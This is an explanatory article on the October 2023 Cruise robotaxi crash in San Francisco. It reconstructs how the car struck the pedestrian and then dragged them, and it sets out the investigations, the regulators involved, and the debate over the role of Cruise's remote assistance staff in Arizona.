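# Remote assistance and the October 2023 Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco

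## The crash, the company and its remote assistance center

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi with no passengers, operated by the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran over a pedestrian near the corner of 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. The pedestrian had entered the crosswalk against the signal. A Nissan with a human driver, traveling in the next lane, struck the pedestrian first, throwing the pedestrian into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then pulled forward about 20 feet with the pedestrian trapped underneath. Cruise staff in Arizona could see and hear through the car and advise it, but they connected while it was already pulling forward, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a reconstruction by the Carnegie Mellon researcher Koopman (2024).

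Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had earlier been asked whether the company could one day remove remote human oversight from its fleet. He replied "Why?", according to The Drive's *Self-Driving Cars May Always Need Human Attention, Cruise CEO Says*. The reply suggests that Vogt saw remote staff as a lasting part of the service, but it doesn't make their purpose clear. They could keep the service running, by telling a stuck car how to get around a construction site, or act as a safeguard, by stopping a car from moving off with someone underneath it. The crash raised the questions of whether Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could have been such a safeguard and whether Cruise had been treating them as one.

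### Cruise and its cars

Cruise began in San Francisco in 2013, and GM acquired it three years later. By the time of the crash, GM held about 79 percent of Cruise's holding company, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with its California regulators. GM had put more than $10 billion into the business over eight years, Mathews (2024) reported in Fortune. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, and GM people controlled it, but GM left day-to-day operations and dealings with regulators to Cruise's own managers.

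In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) gave Cruise its first permit to charge for driverless rides, limited to 30 cars on selected streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and never in heavy rain or fog. By Mathews's count, Cruise had 70 robotaxis in the city by the end of that year. In December 2022 Cruise (2022) applied to run paid driverless service across all of San Francisco, at any hour and at up to 35 mph, starting with 100 cars. The CPUC agreed on August 10, 2023, less than two months before the crash. That November, Cruise recalled the driving software in 950 units, including those in other cities.

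These cars had once carried safety drivers, employees who sat behind the wheel and could take over. Cruise received permission to carry passengers without them in June 2021 and started a driverless ride service that September. In its application, Cruise called its expansion "a measured approach" and reported nearly five million miles of driving. A little over 600,000 of those miles, roughly one in eight, were driverless. During the rest, a person in the car could presumably have taken over.

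On October 2 the car had no safety driver, and Koopman notes that no one was supervising it continuously from a distance either. Koopman considers the removal of safety drivers premature and argues that a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. A safety driver feels the impact and has a brake pedal within reach, while a remote assistant in Arizona has to be connected first and then work out from a screen what has happened.

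### Who regulated the cars

Cruise needed permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars on public roads, so it is the agency that judges how the cars drive. It issued Cruise's deployment permit in September 2021 and suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

The CPUC regulates paid passenger service. To charge for driverless rides, a company must hold a DMV deployment permit and file a passenger safety plan with the CPUC. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved the August expansion, lists what the plan must cover, including how passengers find the right car, how they reach the company during a ride, and how the company responds to hostile people inside or outside the vehicle. The list does not include pedestrians, although the CPUC's legal mandate extends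 to public safety in general.

According to the CPUC's account of its programs, its rules required driverless services to meet the DMV's requirements for remote operators, and companies had to ensure that these operators complied with the permit conditions that apply to drivers. Cruise also committed to recording every conversation between a passenger and a remote operator and keeping the recording for a year. These conditions make remote staff accountable for their conduct but do not establish that a remote operator can stop a car in time.

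The federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate vehicle defects, and an investigation may end in a recall. It also collects crash reports, but it does not issue permits for taxi services. A company whose automated car is in a crash that causes injury or property damage must send NHTSA a written report within a day and then update it.

San Francisco had little formal power over any of this. City agencies protested against the expansion, citing 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, most of them involving Cruise, that 911 calls had brought to light in the last seven months of 2022. CPUC staff concluded that the city's arguments were not valid grounds for a protest and treated them as comments. Cruise had argued that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the DMV.

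### What the Arizona staff did

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives the car without a person in it. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car advice or permission while this system keeps steering and braking. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car in real time. Cruise said its staff did only remote assistance. In an email reproduced by Gizmodo, a company spokesperson said they provided "wayfinding intel" and did not control the car.

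In an emergency, a remote driver can brake, but a remote assistant can only give instructions that the software will accept, and only during a session, a connection between one car and one assistant. Sessions were often precautionary. A car might open one before its software had established that it needed help, for instance because construction blocked its path or it could not identify an object. Some sessions required no action from the assistant.

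The assistants worked in Scottsdale, Arizona, several hundred miles from San Francisco. Mathews describes a control room that operated around the clock, where hourly workers sat in cubicles with three screens each and worked ten-hour shifts, four days a week. They typically suggested routes to cars that were stuck or had no clear way to proceed. Cruise said it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. One former assistant recalled trying to move a car while a man sat on its hood. This account shows that the assistants' work could set a stationary car in motion with people close by, but not how much direct control they had.

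Remote assistants also monitored the Cruise vehicles that still had human drivers. If a driver let go of the steering wheel or blinked too slowly, the assistant alerted a supervisor. This was plainly safety work, but unlike the assistants' work with driverless cars, it involved a person in the driver's seat.

When a Cruise car had a collision, the remote assistants were the first people at the company to learn of it. The car sent the center a short video within seconds and opened an audio and video link. On October 2, firefighters and police used that link to tell the assistant repeatedly to keep the car where it was. The car had already come to its final stop by then. Whether or not the assistants could have done anything earlier, they had a part in protecting the pedestrian during the rescue.

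The Scottsdale building also housed customer service and the dispatchers who sent help to cars on the road. In San Francisco, contractors called Driverless Support Specialists went out to disabled vehicles, and they reached the crash within 10 to 15 minutes. An incident response team paged employees around the country and opened a video meeting and a message channel for them. Koopman places the incident staff in San Francisco, while Mathews places them in Scottsdale. Both may be partly right, since many Cruise employees worked remotely. The people who managed the company's response to a crash were different from those who first saw it, who were contractors in Koopman's account.

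### Minimal risk conditions and safety cases

Cruise told officials that the car's last movement was an attempt to reach a "minimal risk condition," the stable, stopped state that a driverless car is designed to reach when it should not continue its trip. For example, a car reaches this condition when it detects a serious fault, pulls over to the curb and switches on its hazard lights. California's regulations describe it as "a low-risk operating condition." Koopman points out that, despite its name, the condition does not guarantee the least possible risk. It means only that the car has stopped to make a crash less likely.

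Cruise's scheme for handling faults ranked its cars' "degraded states" from 1 to 5, with less driving ability left at each higher number. A car in state 1 could finish its shift, and a car in state 3 could still pull over at the side of the road. A car in state 5 would stop quickly in its lane and wait for a field team to collect it. In comments to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) wrote that most of the early incidents had involved Cruise cars that failed in travel lanes and needed this kind of retrieval.

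A car stopped in a live lane is a hazard to others, so clearing the road reduces the danger in most minor collisions. Cruise's cars did this with an automatic pullover maneuver, a move to the outermost lane. On October 2, the car dragged the pedestrian while performing this maneuver.

Whether remote assistants counted as a protection against such an outcome is a question about Cruise's safety reasoning, and engineers have specific terms for the parts of that reasoning:

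- A **safety mitigation** is a measure that lowers the chance or the severity of a named harm. Automatic emergency braking is one, because it reduces the speed at which a car hits a pedestrian.
- **Safety credit** is the reduction in risk that a safety argument claims for a particular mitigation. If engineers assume that emergency braking will prevent half of a certain type of collision, and lower their injury estimate to match, that half is the credit.
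- A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An example would be a file that argues, from test drives, simulations and fault analyses, that a car is safe enough to carry passengers in one city at up to 35 mph.

A remote center can be useful, and may occasionally prevent an injury, even if the company claims no credit for it in its safety case. A company may also claim credit for remote staff who could not act in the time available, which makes its safety case weaker than it appears. The Arizona center's existence alone is therefore weak evidence of how far Cruise relied on it. The passenger safety plan required by the CPUC does not settle the matter either, because its required contents were policies for looking after passengers.

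### The two investigations

Most of the public evidence about the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for both Cruise and GM, examined what Cruise knew and what it told regulators and the press. It started on October 25, 2023, the day after the DMV's suspension order, and reported in January 2024. The engineering firm Exponent looked for the technical causes of the collision and of the robotaxi's movement afterward. Its report, dated December 12, 2023, is an appendix to Quinn Emanuel's.

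Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former Cruise employees and contractors, but they interviewed no regulators. Where a Cruise employee and an official remember a meeting differently, the report therefore has the employee's account from an interview and the official's only from documents. This bears directly on the report's finding that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead.

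The second gap is more serious for the question of remote assistance. On October 10 and 12, a Cruise employee interviewed members of the Arizona team about the crash. Quinn Emanuel learned of two of these people only after Cruise's layoffs in December. One declined to speak to the firm and the other did not respond, so the lawyers had to work from the employee's notes. Another assistant who was on shift that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever asked about it.

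Exponent's engineers inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and questioned Cruise's engineers. They relied on material that Cruise supplied and wrote that they could not guarantee it was complete. The public version of their report is heavily redacted, which Cruise said was to protect confidential business information. The redactions remove much of the description of how the car classified collisions and most of the detailed analysis of what it did after this one.

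Both firms left Cruise's wider safety processes out of their scope. Quinn Emanuel referred that subject to people with engineering expertise, and Exponent excluded the company's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology." Neither firm therefore tried to establish whether Cruise had claimed safety credit for its remote assistants, so their silence on this is not evidence either way.

Koopman, whose study had no outside funding, recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. That seems sensible, though it matters more for some findings than others. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Because Cruise paid Exponent, the firm had no obvious motive to invent a finding that reflects badly on the company. Conclusions that help Cruise need more support from other sources.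 Koopman's study provides little, because it takes its facts about the crash almost entirely from the same two reports.

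## What the car did, second by second

Exponent's engineers timed the crash from the moment the Cruise car's front bumper first touched the pedestrian. Koopman uses the same timings, and Cruise has accepted Exponent's account of the causes, so the arguments are mostly about how to interpret the figures.

The legal scholar Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Smith also objects to the redactions, which hide even the number of exterior views that the car's cameras can record. Exponent itself wrote that it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. These points cast more doubt on Exponent's judgments than on its timings, because regulators eventually received the full video of the crash and could have checked the order of events. Exponent's opinion on whether a good human driver would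 also have hit the pedestrian helps Cruise and is harder to check.

In the table below, negative times fall before contact. Koopman read the first two speeds from one of Exponent's graphs.

| Seconds from contact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | Pedestrian steps into the crosswalk | about 5.5 mph |
| -5.3 | Pedestrian leaves the Cruise car's lane | about 13.5 mph |
| -2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian | 17.6 mph |
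| -0.78 | Pedestrian lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| -0.25 | Software sends braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits the pedestrian | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Cruise car comes to its first stop | 0 |
| 1.83 | Cruise car starts to pull forward | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Cruise car enters a degraded state | not published |
| 8.8 | Cruise car comes to its final stop | 0 |

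### From the crosswalk to the impact

The Cruise car and the Nissan had stopped side by side at a red light before Market Street, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. The Cruise car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, had picked up a person walking toward the intersection 38.3 seconds before contact. The software correctly labeled this person a pedestrian and kept tracking them as they crossed Market Street and waited on the far corner. The light turned green about ten seconds before contact, and both cars pulled away. The pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection 7.9 seconds before contact, directly ahead of both cars.

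The pedestrian took 2.6 seconds to cross the Cruise car's lane. During that time the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software correctly predicted that the lane would be clear by the time the car arrived. The pedestrian continued into the Nissan's lane and stopped there, with oncoming traffic blocking the rest of the crossing. The video shows the pedestrian waving or signaling, possibly at that traffic, and apparently not looking toward the Nissan.

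By -4.8 seconds, the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. Exponent found that the system compared each path with the Cruise car's own planned route but did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. The Cruise car shifted slightly to the right within its lane and kept accelerating. At -2.9 seconds the Nissan, which had not braked, hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph.

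The pedestrian was walking at 2.6 mph at that moment, but Cruise redacted the direction. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that the pedestrian may have been heading back toward the curb, and therefore toward the Cruise car's lane. If so, the car had a stronger warning than the published text shows. According to Exponent, the software was not predicting that either the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path.

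The Nissan carried the pedestrian for about 1.7 seconds, swerving left across the center line and then back to the right. The pedestrian came off the Nissan 1.17 seconds before the Cruise car hit them, and landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The Cruise car was then 21.5 feet from the point of impact.

The software's tracking of the pedestrian had become intermittent within a second of the Nissan's impact, and its last correct identification came at -0.3 seconds. The car braked because the system detected "occupied space" ahead, meaning something it could not track accurately. The system predicted a collision at -0.41 seconds and sent commands to brake and steer at -0.25 seconds. Brakes take time to build up force, so the car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit the pedestrian. Its left front wheel ran over the pedestrian about a quarter of a second later.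 Most of the braking came after contact, and the car first stopped at 1.78 seconds.

### Whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian

Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable," even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, and that a reasonable human driver would likely have hit the pedestrian too. It listed the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Cruise and Reuters both went further than Exponent. When Cruise published the investigation, it wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. A Reuters story carried by Carrier Management reported that Exponent had found the car could not have predicted the accident.

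In its argument about human drivers, Exponent assumed from earlier research that a driver needs 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. The car would then need another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. Stopping would therefore take at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the Cruise car's. Exponent added that some drivers might not have noticed the first impact, because of glare, surprise or the pillar beside the windshield.

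Adding the two times together, however, is too strict a test, because the car did not have to be stationary by the moment of the real collision to avoid contact. A braking car reaches a given point later than one that does not brake, and may stop short of it. Exponent allowed for this in its analysis of the automated system, calculating that a braking request at -0.78 seconds would have prevented contact, although the car would still have been rolling at time zero.

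If the same limit applies to a human driver who brakes equally hard, the driver had about 2.1 seconds to respond to the Nissan's impact. A driver at the fast end of Exponent's range of response times would just have avoided the pedestrian, but a driver in most of that range would not. Exponent also cites a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for drivers who expect a hazard, so a driver who was already wary of the person stranded in the next lane might have stopped with half a second or more to spare. These estimates apply only if the driver saw the Nissan's impact as a reason to brake at once. Exponent's general conclusion about human drivers may still be right, but its figures show a closer case than its wording suggests.

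The report also gives two different times for when the Nissan's brake lights came on, a cue that a human driver might have used. They came on 0.1 seconds after the Nissan hit the pedestrian according to the summary, but at -1.07 seconds, 0.1 seconds after the pedestrian came off the Nissan, according to the detailed video analysis. Koopman uses the later time, which fits the video frames Exponent describes. The earlier time would have given a driver in the next lane about 1.7 seconds more to notice the lights.

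Exponent's conclusion about the automated system is harder to reconcile with its own figures. Exponent wrote that contact might not have been avoidable even if the system had responded to the Nissan's impact at -2.9 seconds. But if braking at -0.78 seconds would have prevented contact, such a system would have had about two seconds to start braking. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the full report, points out that Cruise redacted the stopping-distance data that might explain this. On the published figures, Koopman is right that physics did not rule out stopping in time.

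Koopman makes three arguments against the car, of unequal strength. The first is that it may have violated California's vehicle code in the seconds before anyone was hit. The code requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down, or take other action needed to protect the pedestrian. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane. Koopman thinks the requirement applies whatever the traffic signal shows. The phrase about other action leaves some room for argument, but speeding up is hard to describe as protecting the pedestrian.

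If the car had held 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane instead of speeding up, it would have been about 40 feet from the point of contact when the pedestrian landed, rather than 21.5 feet, according to a rough calculation from the published speeds. It could then have stopped in time, even with the same delay before braking. Whether a careful driver would have held back is a matter of judgment. The light was green and the pedestrian had cleared the car's lane, but was still standing in the crosswalk a few feet to the side.

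Koopman also argues that the car did not respond to the collision in the next lane. Its speed stayed at about 17.6 mph for the following second and then rose slightly. Cruise's staff thought it unreasonable to expect the car to respond. Notes for a meeting with NHTSA on the morning after the crash describe the pedestrian as being well past the car's lane. After a meeting with the DMV that day, a Cruise lawyer agreed with a colleague that the regulator's questions about anticipating such a collision were an "insane hypothetical."

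Koopman replies that it is quite foreseeable for a car to throw a pedestrian into another lane. The Cruise car needed only to slow down because someone nearby had just been hit, not to predict where the pedestrian would land. This is the strongest of the three criticisms, because the precaution was simple and the car had more than two seconds to take it. Exponent itself accepted that some reasonable drivers would have braked or steered away in response to the Nissan's impact.

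Koopman's third criticism is that the car was slow to brake once the pedestrian had landed in front of it. The software took about half a second to send a braking command. This criticism is weaker as an argument that the car could have avoided contact, since that would have required braking with no delay. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable in practice, and that a system that reacts too readily will brake for objects that are not there. Luu found the half-second delay surprising, but a former industry executive whom Luu consulted did not. Earlier braking would at least have reduced the force of the impact. Exponent agreed that this was possible but did not calculate by how much.

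Koopman also objects that Exponent changes its standard of comparison partway through its account. Exponent treats the car's acceleration toward the crosswalk as acceptable because the software's prediction was accurate, which is a standard for a very capable machine. It then excuses the car's failure to avoid the pedestrian because a human could not have reacted in time. The objection is persuasive, since robotaxi companies often argue that their cars are safer than human drivers because they have better sensors and faster reactions.

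In a statement in the CPUC's records, Cruise reported that it had simulated one of its cars in the Nissan's place, and that this car would have detected and avoided the pedestrian. The result may be a fair criticism of the Nissan's driver, who was most at fault according to the police report, but it does not help establish what the Cruise car could have done from its own lane.

### Why the car moved again

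After the first stop, the car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake, and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Cruise had serviced one of the car's cameras that morning, but tests had confirmed the problem was solved. The car moved forward because of how its designers had programmed it to respond to a collision, and because it had wrong information about this one.

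Cruise's collision software first determined from sensor data whether something had hit the car. It then estimated how severe the collision was from the type of object and the part of the car that had been hit (front, rear, left or right). If the software rated the collision as more severe, the car was to make an emergency stop where it was. For a less severe collision, it was to carry out the pullover maneuver, which Exponent calls an outermost lane stop.

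The software inferred which part of the car had been hit from its record of where nearby objects had been just before the impact. That record depended on lidar, which was no longer detecting most of the pedestrian at close range. Koopman attributes this to the car's body, which blocks the sensors' view of the area closest to it. Only one of the pedestrian's legs remained in view, raised and bent outward toward the next lane. Earlier tracking had also been intermittent, so the software had no reliable position to use instead. It placed the pedestrian beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit the pedestrian. Because of that error, the software selected the pullover maneuver instead of an emergency stop. Exponent calls the error the root cause of the second movement.

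The pullover maneuver should still have left the car where it was, because the car was already in the outermost lane. A bike lane, marked off by flexible posts, was on its right. But the car's semantic map, which labels the lanes and other features of the road, had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The software therefore rejected the car's position as a stopping place and moved the car forward to find another. The Reuters story describes this as an error about the car's own location, but Exponent found that the error was in the map's labeling.

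Cruise followed Exponent's ranking in describing the map error as a contributing factor and "not a leading cause," but this may understate the map's importance. On Exponent's description, the car moved only because the map was wrong and the software also recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop if the software had recorded a frontal impact, and with a correct map it would already have met the location requirement for an outermost lane stop. The better reason to give the side-impact error more weight is that it concerned the pedestrian directly. A correct map would have prevented the dragging on this street, but not on one where the car really was in an inner lane.

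Exponent rejected the explanation that the car moved because its software had stopped identifying the pedestrian as a person. When judging collisions, Cruise's software put motor vehicles and other large objects in one group and vulnerable road users, meaning people who are not inside a vehicle, in another. It also put every small or unclassified object in the second group, so it treated the "occupied space" in front of the car as a possible pedestrian. A correct label would have led to the same response, because the software would still have had the wrong position for the pedestrian.

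This default was a sensible precaution, and Koopman lists it among the things that went right. But it also means the car drove on after hitting something its software was treating as a possible person. Cruise had decided that this was acceptable after a side impact. Koopman considers that decision a mistake however good the tracking was, and suggests that criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have influenced it. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the design and its justification, but Cruise redacted their contents, so the public record does not show whether the company had considered the danger of a person under the car.

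There is some evidence that the pullover was the intended response to what the software had recorded. Before the meeting with NHTSA, Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, prepared an explanation for the second movement. According to notes that Luu reproduces, his explanation was that the car had detected a minor collision, and the design allowed a pullover after one. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, describing the same preparation, attribute the "minor" label to the remote assistance staff. The staff's label cannot explain why the car moved, because they connected only after it had started to pull forward.

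The wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the moment of contact until the final stop, including during the pullover. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman infers that Cruise had not trained the system on images of this kind, which is plausible, but the published part of Exponent's report does not confirm it. The camera's view was enough to reveal the danger without a sensor underneath the car. The software recall that November was meant to correct the underlying problems.

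### Why the car stopped after 20 feet

Cruise had programmed the pullover maneuver to continue for up to 100 feet, or one full block, while the car looked for a place to stop. The car stopped well short of that because the pedestrian's body was interfering with its wheels, and the software classified this interference as an equipment fault.

The first sign of a problem came at 3.8 seconds, about two seconds into the maneuver. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and the traction control system, which limits wheel spin, activated. The car continued the maneuver as the rotation of its left rear wheel diverged from that of the other three. At 5.8 seconds, the accumulated difference was large enough to put the car into a degraded state. Its diagnostic system had identified the problem as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to Luu's notes on Quinn Emanuel's timeline.

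Exponent writes that the degraded state caused the car to "initiate an immediate stop," but the car took another three seconds to stop. Koopman points out that this fits a different entry in Cruise's own scheme, in which a car that has lost part of its main driving system slows gradually while steering toward a safe place. That response makes sense for a car with a faulty sensor in moving traffic, but not for one with a person underneath, because every additional foot could cause further injury.

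At a meeting the next day, Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet when it detected interference with its tire. The early stop did limit the harm, and Koopman counts the fault detection among the things that worked. But the fault detection was not a safeguard against dragging a person, because it depended on the pedestrian's body disturbing one wheel enough to resemble a broken sensor, and it took effect only after about four seconds of movement.

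## Four views of what the crash showed about remote assistance

The public argument about Cruise's remote staff began in November 2023, about a month after the crash, when The New York Times reported that the staff intervened every few miles. Four positions emerged over the following months, partly in answer to different questions. Vogt defended how Cruise ran its fleet. Critics such as Gary Marcus and Missy Cummings asked whether the public had a true picture of the cars. Koopman examined why the car moved off after the collision, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers examined why Cruise lost its permit.

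### Cruise: the car drives and people advise

Vogt replied to the newspaper on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The Times had counted how often a car opened a session, which Vogt considered a poor measure of how much help it needed. Teslarati's *Cruise CEO explains robotaxi fleet's human remote assistance system* quotes his post at length. He wrote that many sessions ended before the assistant had looked at anything, because the car had solved the problem itself, and that many others were requests for confirmation that the assistant answered in seconds. Only some involved guiding a car through a difficult situation. Overall, he wrote, assistants were helping for a few percent of the cars' driving time.

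Vogt concluded that "there isn't a huge cost benefit to optimizing much further." A remote assistant can serve several cars, while a safety driver can attend to only one, so once the assistants' share of the work is small, reducing it further saves little money. Vogt also thought it useful to have people review certain situations. For these reasons, Vogt had answered "Why?" when asked about removing remote oversight altogether.

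Vogt's argument was about cost and frequency. The wider industry makes a claim about who is responsible for safety, which Koopman describes and then disputes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. The AVSC, an industry group, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, as Cruise did. Companies infer that if the remote worker has no steering wheel, the computer is the driver and is therefore responsible for safety.

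A good engineering reason to make the car responsible is that a connection can lag or drop out. A car that needs a distant person to keep it from hurting someone becomes dangerous whenever the connection fails. Cruise's critics also point out that connections are unreliable.

This reasoning implies that the October 2 crash exposed a fault in the driving software, not a gap in remote assistance, because the car was supposed to handle the first seconds after a collision by itself. Cruise's leaders discussed the crash in similar terms the next day. Engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect pedestrians who were underneath them or outside the area closest to them. The fix under discussion did not address when a car should wait for human help. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against grounding the fleet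 because of the cars' overall safety record, according to Quinn Emanuel. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case," meaning a situation so unusual that the software's designers could hardly have prepared for it.

### Marcus and Cummings: more help than the public knew

Marcus, a writer on artificial intelligence who has been skeptical of driverless cars since 2016, responded to the Times article within a day. *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?* credits the roboticist Rodney Brooks with noticing how significant the intervention figure was. Cruise had presented its cars as autonomous. If they needed help every few miles, and the company employed more support staff than it had cars, they were much less capable than the public had reason to believe. Brooks thought the word "autonomous" barely applied.

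The title refers to Theranos, a company that promised a wide range of medical tests from a few drops of blood and could not deliver them. Marcus leaves open whether driverless cars will one day work as promised, but he argues that Cruise may have been selling a future ability as a present one, while people out of sight did what the cars could not.

Marcus cautioned that the Times had not explained what counted as an intervention, so Cruise might have been "super careful" and asked for help with things that hardly mattered. He thought judgment should wait: "We really need to know what the teleoperators are doing, and why." When Vogt's post appeared a few hours later, Marcus took it as confirmation that the cars needed very regular help. The post did confirm that the cars often requested help, but Vogt's explanation was close to the innocent one Marcus had considered possible.

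In a follow-up essay, *Rethinking "driverless cars"*, Marcus argues that people had been using two categories but needed three: cars that drive themselves, cars that assist a driver in the front seat, and cars that rely on a call center. Marcus regards the call-center arrangement as ordinary driver assistance with the human assistant located elsewhere. If that is right, published comparisons between human drivers and driverless cars compared people with machines that had an unknown amount of human help. Regulators had not asked for data on that help, so nobody outside the companies could estimate how safe the cars would be without it.

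Marcus also predicted that full self-driving was a long way off and that the industry would come to look like an epic failure. The complaint about missing data does not depend on that forecast, and it still applied after Cruise's taxi service ended. In 2026 Senator Markey's office asked seven other operators of automated vehicles how often remote staff intervened, and all seven refused to disclose it.

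Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University and has worked at NHTSA, told Marcus that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving." She developed the argument in early 2025 in *Missy Cummings*, an episode of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, saying that cars are far from autonomous when teams of people elsewhere interpret signs for them and help them out of trouble. No regulator had set standards for this work, despite more than 30 years of research on operating military drones remotely.

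Cummings then applied the argument to the crash, attributing the severity of the pedestrian's injuries to the lack of a large red button in Cruise's center. Robots normally have such a button so that a supervisor can stop them when they malfunction. This criticism goes well beyond the complaint about publicity, because it implies that Cruise used remote staff for everyday driving but gave them no way to stop a car that was doing harm. Cummings has some connection to the dispute, having disclosed occasional paid work for the state of California, whose regulators suspended Cruise.

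Cummings also wrote a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report. Koopman recommends the commentary for its perspective on the poor coordination between Cruise's remote staff and its incident team.

### Koopman: the car should have waited

The car's software had registered a collision with something it was treating as a possible pedestrian, and it had just lost track of a person a few feet away. Koopman argues that a car with this information should not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who may be underneath it.

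Software is poorly suited to making that judgment. Crash scenes vary widely and may be missing from its training data, and the collision may have damaged the car's sensors. Koopman told Axios' *Future of Mobility* that people have an amazing ability to "muddle through a novel situation," which is where machine learning performs worst.

Moving a car when somebody is underneath it can cause severe injuries, while waiting unnecessarily only blocks a lane for a short time. Koopman therefore concludes that a brief wait for a remote assistant is justified after a collision, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving.

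On October 2 the car contacted the Arizona center, where Cruise had people to answer the cars, but its software moved the car without waiting for an answer. Cruise's leaders knew this by the next morning. In a message that Luu transcribes, West told six colleagues that the car had moved one to two lengths "before RA [remote assistance] connection."

Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that someone called on only occasionally needs time to understand what is happening and may respond too late. Such a person may be able to help reliably only after the car has made itself stable, which on October 2 would have required it to remain at its first stop. Koopman therefore does not assume that an assistant could have rescued the pedestrian once the car was moving again. Koopman would have preferred a safety driver in the car and proposes waiting only as a minimum.

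Koopman therefore rejects part of the critics' case, writing that Cruise's frequent use of remote staff should not have caused a scandal, because other companies do the same for good reason. The danger is a car that fails to recognize that it needs help. Pressure to keep the number of requests low gives a company's engineers an incentive to remove some that safety requires.

Koopman also rejects the industry's position on responsibility. Deciding whether a car may move after it has possibly hit a pedestrian can injure someone, even if the person deciding has no steering wheel. Koopman imagines that the Cruise car had waited, and that an assistant had told it to pull over and then ignored the sights and sounds of the dragging. Few people would consider that assistant blameless, even though the job would still have been called assistance.

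In January 2024 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, entered an intersection on a red light because a remote operator had given it the wrong instruction. A moped rider with a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but no injuries were reported. Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for whatever the computer does, including acting on bad advice, unless a qualified human driver has fully taken over. Koopman warns that without this rule, companies could let low-paid assistants take the blame for the system's failures.

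### Quinn Emanuel: a failure of leadership and disclosure

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers set out to explain why Cruise lost its driverless permits, not why the pedestrian was injured. They reasoned that regulators responsible for public safety need to know all the important facts about a serious crash. Cruise's leaders knew by the morning of October 3, before the company briefed its regulators, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. But its representatives relied on a video to show what had happened and did not mention the dragging themselves, even when a poor internet connection interrupted playback.

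Quinn Emanuel concluded that the DMV's suspension order was "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound." The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment, weak coordination and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and wrote that there was "no captain of the ship." They did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. On this account, Cruise might have kept its permit despite the crash if it had told regulators promptly and plainly what the car had done.

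GM accepted this explanation. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that the company blamed poor leadership and hoped that admitting it would help get the cars back on the road. GM had an interest in blaming Cruise's managers, many of whom had already left. Smith points out that the report, written for both GM and Cruise, quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's own.

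Remote assistants play a small part in this explanation, as witnesses. Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise for apparently not speaking to the assistants who had dealt with the car until an internal review the following week or later. It recommended consulting assistants after a crash because they see it first. Its other recommendations include new leadership, training in regulatory requirements, and having both a lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve crash reports. None addresses whether a car should wait for an assistant before it moves, which was a question of vehicle safety and therefore outside the firm's assignment.

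### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

The critics and Koopman can both be right. A fleet can depend on people for routine trouble and still lack their help in an emergency, because a car waits for help only when its software classifies the situation as requiring it. Software can fairly easily recognize a blocked lane as a reason to wait. On October 2, the software selected the pullover maneuver, which did not require the car to wait for help. Frequent requests for help in ordinary traffic are therefore weak evidence that a car will wait for help in an emergency.

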